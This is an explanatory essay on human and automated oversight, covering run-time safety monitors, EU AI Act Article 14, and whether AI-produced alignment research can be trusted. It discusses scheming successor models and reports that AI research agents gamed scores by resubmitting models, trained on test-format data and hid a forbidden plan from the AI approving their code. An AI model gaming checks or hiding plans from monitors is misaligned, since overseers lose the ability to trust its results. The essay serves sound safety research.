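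The US Air Force has used a similar system on F-16 fighters since 2014, except that the untrusted controller is a human pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot doesn't react, perhaps because high acceleration has made them pass out, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. It waits until almost the last moment because pilots would not tolerate a system that kept interfering with deliberate low flying.

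The monitor checks a narrow safety condition, not how well the controller does its job. If the drone delivered a parcel to the wrong house or circled until its battery was low, the monitor would not intervene as long as the drone stayed away from the airport. Engineers can add a boundary for the battery, but delivering to the right house is part of the task itself.

### When nobody can write the boundary

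A monitor needs a way to detect danger that doesn't depend on the system it monitors. If the runway finder's camera is the only source of information about the runway's location, the monitor can't detect when the network has identified a road as the runway. An independent radio signal or satellite position could reveal the mistake, but only where the equipment exists and is accurate enough.

It also needs a safe backup. Some insulin pumps suspend insulin when a sensor predicts that the patient's blood sugar will soon fall too low. This works much like the drone's monitor and guards against a serious danger of automatic dosing. But the backup protects only against low blood sugar, because suspending insulin can't correct high blood sugar and makes it worse if the suspension lasts too long.

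It is hard to write a useful boundary for a sepsis diagnosis. To enforce a rule that the program must not miss a case, the monitor would have to detect sepsis itself, which is the task the program was built to do. There is also no safe default, because withholding antibiotics could kill a patient who has sepsis, while giving them to everyone would cause side effects and encourage resistant bacteria. Run-time assurance is therefore most useful for physical systems with measurable limits and a reliable way to retreat from them, and much less useful for advice.

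### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers many kinds of high-risk AI, from systems that screen job applicants to those used by the police. Its Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to do this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
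- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But Article 14 sets no maximum miss rate and does not generally require anyone to check each output. An overseer who is allowed to reverse a decision will do so only if they can tell it is wrong. Knowing about automation bias isn't enough, as the trained doctors in the Pakistani trial showed. The stop button helps only if stopping is safe, and engineers have to arrange that in advance, as they do for the drone.

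Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for instance by their faces. At least two qualified people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Requiring separate checks is important because few of the double checks by nurses in one study were fully independent.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Article 14 will not apply directly to aircraft even then. The Act instead requires EU lawmakers to take its high-risk requirements into account when they write aviation rules, which is one reason for EASA's proposals.

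### Who checks, and how much time they have

The table compares the American, aviation and EU approaches, with two rows each for American medicine and aviation because their methods differ so much.

| Approach | Who checks | What they check | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exempt medical software | The doctor | The basis of each recommendation | Enough to review it, or the software isn't exempt |
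| US authorised medical device | The developer and FDA, with the doctor making the final decision | Accuracy on patients whose condition is known | Months before release (11 for the ImmunoScore), then perhaps minutes for each patient |
| Aviation software assurance | Engineers and the aviation authority | The chain from requirements to code, or to data for learned systems | Months or years before flight |
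| Run-time assurance | A verified monitor | Whether the backup can still keep the aircraft safe | A fraction of a second |
| EU Article 14 | A person assigned to oversee the system | How the system is working and, where they can judge it, its output | No set minimum |

Much of the difference between medicine and aviation comes from how much time there is to check an output. A doctor can review the evidence for a decision that can wait. For an urgent decision, someone has to do most of the checking in advance, or a machine has to check something simple enough to judge immediately.

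Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses review time only in general terms, by requiring oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Two bank employees could both have the power to reverse a loan decision, but only the one with two days to review it, rather than ten seconds, could look into the applicant's finances. The FDA's rule is clearer, because software for urgent decisions can't qualify for the exemption from device regulation merely by having a doctor approve its advice.

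## Can AI-produced safety research be checked well enough to rely on?

Doctors can check a sepsis score against the records of patients whose condition they already know. Researchers will have to decide whether AI systems more capable than any built so far are safe to use, and they have no such records for those systems. Several plans would have AI do much of the research needed for that decision.

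Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend. According to the podcast AXRP (2023), OpenAI set up a team in 2023 that hoped to build a trustworthy AI researcher about as good as a human one, then use it to solve the rest of the problem within four years. The main reason to automate this work is speed. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), argues that if AI greatly accelerates the development of more capable AI while safety work still depends on a few people, they probably won't have enough time.

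Bowkis and colleagues describe how such a plan might work. People and the current AI system study its successor and combine their findings into an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the successor is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the probability is high enough, the developer deploys the new system, which then helps to assess the next one.

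Errors could build up along such a chain. Suppose each assessment has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous system, independently of the others. Over ten generations, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 40%. The first mistake would also make later ones more likely, because a scheming system would help produce the evidence about its successor.

### Judging the research or the researcher

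Carlsmith distinguishes between judging an output and judging the process that produced it. To find out whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a reader can judge the output by working through its claims, or judge the process by asking who wrote it and how other physicists reviewed it. Likewise, someone can check a dose against the label or rely on a track record.

Most real evaluations combine the two. A manager who reviews a program may catch innocent mistakes but miss bugs the programmer deliberately hid. The review can still be good enough if the manager has reason to think the programmer is honest. Researchers usually have this kind of evidence about their colleagues, but much less about an AI. An equally careful reading may therefore justify less confidence in an AI's paper than in a colleague's.

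How well people can judge the output depends on the kind of research. Research that tries to improve a number, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests, is the easiest to judge. Most science is harder because results need interpretation, but experiments and mathematics rule out some interpretations. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, people can't rely on experiments or mathematics and can only think and argue, as in philosophy or long-range forecasting. The category depends on how people can test an idea, so it excludes relativity, a huge conceptual advance whose predictions physicists could test.

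Much alignment research is experimental, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating that part. Researchers can look inside a model and rerun an experiment in hours, which biologists can rarely do. He worries more about conceptual work, such as identifying how a future system might fail or judging a method that nobody can test yet. He proposes automating the experimental work first, then using it to find better ways of judging the conceptual work.

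He is cautiously optimistic that people could build an AI as good as the best human alignment researchers without major untestable conceptual advances. But he accepts that arguing that this AI is safe is partly conceptual work, because someone has to combine many experimental results into one judgement of risk. The decision to deploy it would therefore depend on conceptual reasoning, which is the kind people are worst at checking.

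### Tasks on which human judgement is flawed

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated alignment research could produce catastrophically misleading assessments even if no AI is scheming. Their argument begins with fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success, so competent experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people reliably recognise buses in pictures, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture show a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement is systematically flawed, because asking more people then tends to repeat the error. Most 19th-century physicists, for instance, believed without good evidence that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether.

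Alignment research includes such tasks because researchers can't directly measure what they care about. They can't give a very capable system a real chance to cause a catastrophe to see whether it would. Instead they use proxies, such as tests of honesty, experiments on weaker models trained to misbehave, or internal signals that may indicate deception. Someone then has to judge how much these results reveal about the system in real use. Even a routine search for misbehaviour involves deciding what to look for and how to interpret what the model does.

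Other sciences recover from bad judgements because later experiments expose them. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, notes that the most direct feedback is often the least safe. Testing a drug in a petri dish harms nobody but may not predict its effect on patients, and a patient may die before a doctor learns that the drug doesn't work. A developer that wants its AI to make money can start with a simulated trading account, move to a real one and learn from losses it can afford. Griffin suspects that alignment research has no such intermediate steps, because the direct test of a superhuman system is to deploy it.

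### Ten studies with one assumption

An assessment can also be wrong even when researchers honestly report the uncertainty of each study behind it. Suppose ten studies all indicate that the next system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, the probability that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. If the whole risk is that one shared assumption is wrong, the probability is 10%, and the last nine studies do nothing to reduce it.

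Even a small overlap can greatly raise the chance that every study is misleading. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% risk of being misleading, of which 1 percentage point comes from a shared assumption that might be false and the rest is independent. The chance that all ten are misleading is about 1%, a hundred million times as high as if the studies were fully independent. Another 90 studies with the same assumption would leave that chance at about 1%.

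Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that could share an error because they all rely on the same theory of how AI systems come to behave as they do. Studies can also share errors because the same AI model wrote them, or because the people who reviewed them have the same biases. Some of these connections are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique to examine a model's internals, but others can appear suddenly. If a new system learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would fail at the same time.

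Engineers who argue for the safety of complex machines sometimes draw a network showing how their pieces of evidence depend on each other. Such a network would help in assessing AI-produced research, but only with the dependencies that somebody has noticed. Another option is to base the assessment on a few key papers, but if an AI selects them from thousands, people have to trust its selection.

### Why an AI's errors may be harder to find

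Human research also contains errors that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect more trouble with research by AI:

- Training rewards work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that people don't notice.
- An AI may make mistakes that no person would make. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model under test what the test is for.
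- Copies of a model have the same weights and training data, so they are more likely than human researchers to make the same mistake.
- AI can produce far more research, which makes connections between studies harder to trace and puts reviewers under pressure to hurry.
- A solution for very capable systems may depend on arguments that people can't follow at all.

The first reason is well supported, because models trained against a checker learn to get past it. The second is less clear. Reviewers looking for familiar mistakes may miss a strange one, but a strange mistake may also be obvious, as the file name is to anyone who reads it. The fifth reason mostly concerns later systems, because people can still follow most of what current ones do. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how often reviewers miss errors in AI research compared with human research, so their case for a difference rests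 on argument.

They also warn about the point when AI systems begin to design the measures of success as well as pursue them. A hidden flaw in such a measure would affect every later study that used it.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

In the most informative experiment so far, AI systems acting as researchers worked on problems whose solutions a computer could score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of misbehaviour for which tests already existed. Their paper is titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, and Anthropic also published the study under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

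Five AI agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read earlier research, described new training methods in short papers, and used each method to train a small model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored each model on three to five tests. The agents knew the names of the tests and could build on each other's results, but never saw the test questions.

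On each test, a method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. The overall score was the geometric mean of these scores, which penalises uneven results. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third would score 43% overall, while an ordinary average would give 63%. A method that made no progress on one test would score zero overall. The table shows the best result for each kind of misbehaviour.

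| Misbehaviour | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Contradicts its own belief under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
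| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the researchers had kept secret from the agents. For power seeking and privacy, this test was an unseen part of a benchmark the agents had already worked on, so it was less demanding. Selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They nearly always reduced misbehaviour in audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another scores the response. When agents tried to improve results on only one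 test, the gains did not carry over, which is a good reason to use several tests.

The study also compared the agents with 28 people who had published on these problems and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On all seven problems for which people submitted ideas, the agents found a method that beat the best human one, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. For sycophancy, the agents closed 26% of the gap and the best human idea closed 12%. But the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. More surprisingly, the agents did no better when they started from a human idea.

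A smaller experiment came closer to the plan of using one system to align a more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on the Petri audits, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for the Petri score, so the audit was not an independent check in this experiment. Both figures cover only the ten kinds of misbehaviour.

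### How far the scores can be trusted

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in their main study, and none of the methods they reported came from those attempts. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to get a higher score through random variation. Other agents used training data that imitated the format of a test, or hid a forbidden plan from the AI that approved their code. These figures cover only detected cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 ran the agents, approved their code and confirmed the cases of cheating, so it could have overlooked the same tricks in all three roles.

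All ten reported methods also reduced the ability to follow instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The methods still passed the study's check for lost ability because its samples were too small to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. The check could rule out a collapse in ability, but a developer would need a larger test before using any of the methods.

Anyone with the code and the models can fix these weaknesses by running a bigger test or writing a new one. This kind of research is therefore about as checkable as software with good tests, and people can use a working method without trusting the AI that invented it.

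The experiment provides much less evidence about the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues, because people had done the fuzzy part before the agents started. They had chosen the problems, decided which tests measured them and inspected examples from each test. Nobody can write a test for a kind of misbehaviour they haven't thought of, so agents would have no score to improve. The study also did not test whether the gains survive long training on other tasks, or whether an agent could judge if a model with good scores was safe to deploy.

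### Leike's reply

In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike accepts that fuzzy tasks are a serious obstacle. He now works at Anthropic, and reports that researchers there made little progress on the hard ones despite working on them for much of 2025. But he thinks automated research can still succeed, partly because researchers have found ways to measure progress in many areas of alignment. He also argues that people need only an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well, rather than having to align a far superhuman system themselves. They should be able to understand this AI's work because it is in their own field.

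Leike's evidence is that Anthropic's models behaved much better in automated audits by the end of 2025 than they had in May. Adding some training data and tasks reduced one kind of misbehaviour to about zero. This shows that developers can correct faults they can observe. But Leike calls the audits very imperfect and says that current methods won't work the same way once people can no longer understand what the models do.

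Being able to read an AI's work also doesn't guarantee finding its errors. The doctors in Biro's experiment could read every message the AI had drafted but missed most of the planted mistakes. Alignment researchers would probably do better with more time, but they would also have to check longer and more complicated documents.

If an AI lacks a good sense of which research matters, Leike suggests letting it try many ideas, selecting the interesting results and having it replicate them several times. Replication would expose results that came from chance, but not a faulty assumption that every copy of the model shares. One commenter on his post adds that fuzzy judgement isn't confined to a few steps that people could check separately, since even writing code for an experiment involves choices about what to plot and which patterns to mention.

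### Learning from easier tasks

If people can't check the hardest work, they could train an AI on easier work and rely on its good performance carrying over to the hardest. Carlsmith gives an example with three levels of physics problem, where people can check answers only at the first two. They train the AI on the first level and test it on the second. If it does well, they have some evidence that it will do well on the third.

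Bowkis and colleagues reply that nobody can measure success on the third level directly. The inference assumes that moving from the second level to the third is like moving from the first to the second, much as engineers assume that a falling failure rate will keep falling. For example, a model trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests might predict them very well without learning to design a test that reveals real dishonesty. AI's success at writing is also weak evidence, because people are fairly good at judging writing.

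Researchers can at least test this kind of inference where they know the answer. They could give a model the early notes from a finished research project that is too recent to be in its training data, and see whether it reaches the right conclusions. Carlsmith suggests a similar test in which physicists who don't know string theory use an AI to reproduce recent results in the field. Repeated success would be real evidence, though it would come from questions that people had managed to settle.

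In the Anthropic study, the training methods carried over to new tests and larger models. This result is evidence about how the trained models behave, but not about how well the agents would judge a question that has no score.

### Using AI to review AI

AI could also help people check the research by splitting a large question into smaller ones, or two AI systems could debate the answer. Bowkis and colleagues think this is worthwhile if each smaller question is easier to judge than the original. But some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy, such as how relevant an experiment on a small model is to a much larger one. Existing methods also don't provide a way to combine answers that are uncertain and depend on the same assumptions.

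*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI judges proposals for safety research. Ten researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, and the resulting benchmark contains 92 pairs in which one researcher confidently preferred one proposal by a wide margin. Other researchers' scores favored the same proposal 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, which, with so few pairs, is barely distinguishable from guessing. The other models did no better than chance. Some of them gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to.

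Newer models may well do better, but the human results suggest that better models won't remove disagreement among the researchers judging the work. Before discussion, researchers comparing proposals for the same question agreed on which was better only 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Discussing the proposals and keeping only confident judgements raised agreement to 68%. An AI trained on the first judgements would have had almost nothing consistent to learn from. Even the judgements researchers agreed on could be wrong, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research.

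Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that AI is rapidly taking over the technical work of alignment research, leaving people to turn vague concerns into precise questions and decide which ones matter. In March 2026, he thought AI was unlikely to replace human judgement in these tasks within 18 months.

More hopefully, Carlsmith argues that companies have strong commercial reasons to improve evaluation methods, because they also want AI to do biology and business strategy, where results are hard to judge. But he cautions that the solutions might arrive too late, and that mistakes in those fields usually leave a chance to try again.

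### Trying to break the results

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that every safety claim remain provisional until several teams have tried to refute it, and that the field reward these attempts as highly as original discoveries. This would catch many errors that a single team misses. To catch errors caused by an assumption they all share, the teams would have to use different methods and preferably different AI models.

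Reviewers could also measure how many errors they miss. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use AI to hide errors in research papers while another team, also assisted by AI, tries to find them. A developer could use the resulting miss rate to decide how much confidence an assessment deserves. As with planted dosing errors, the hidden errors would have to resemble the ones that AI researchers make unintentionally.
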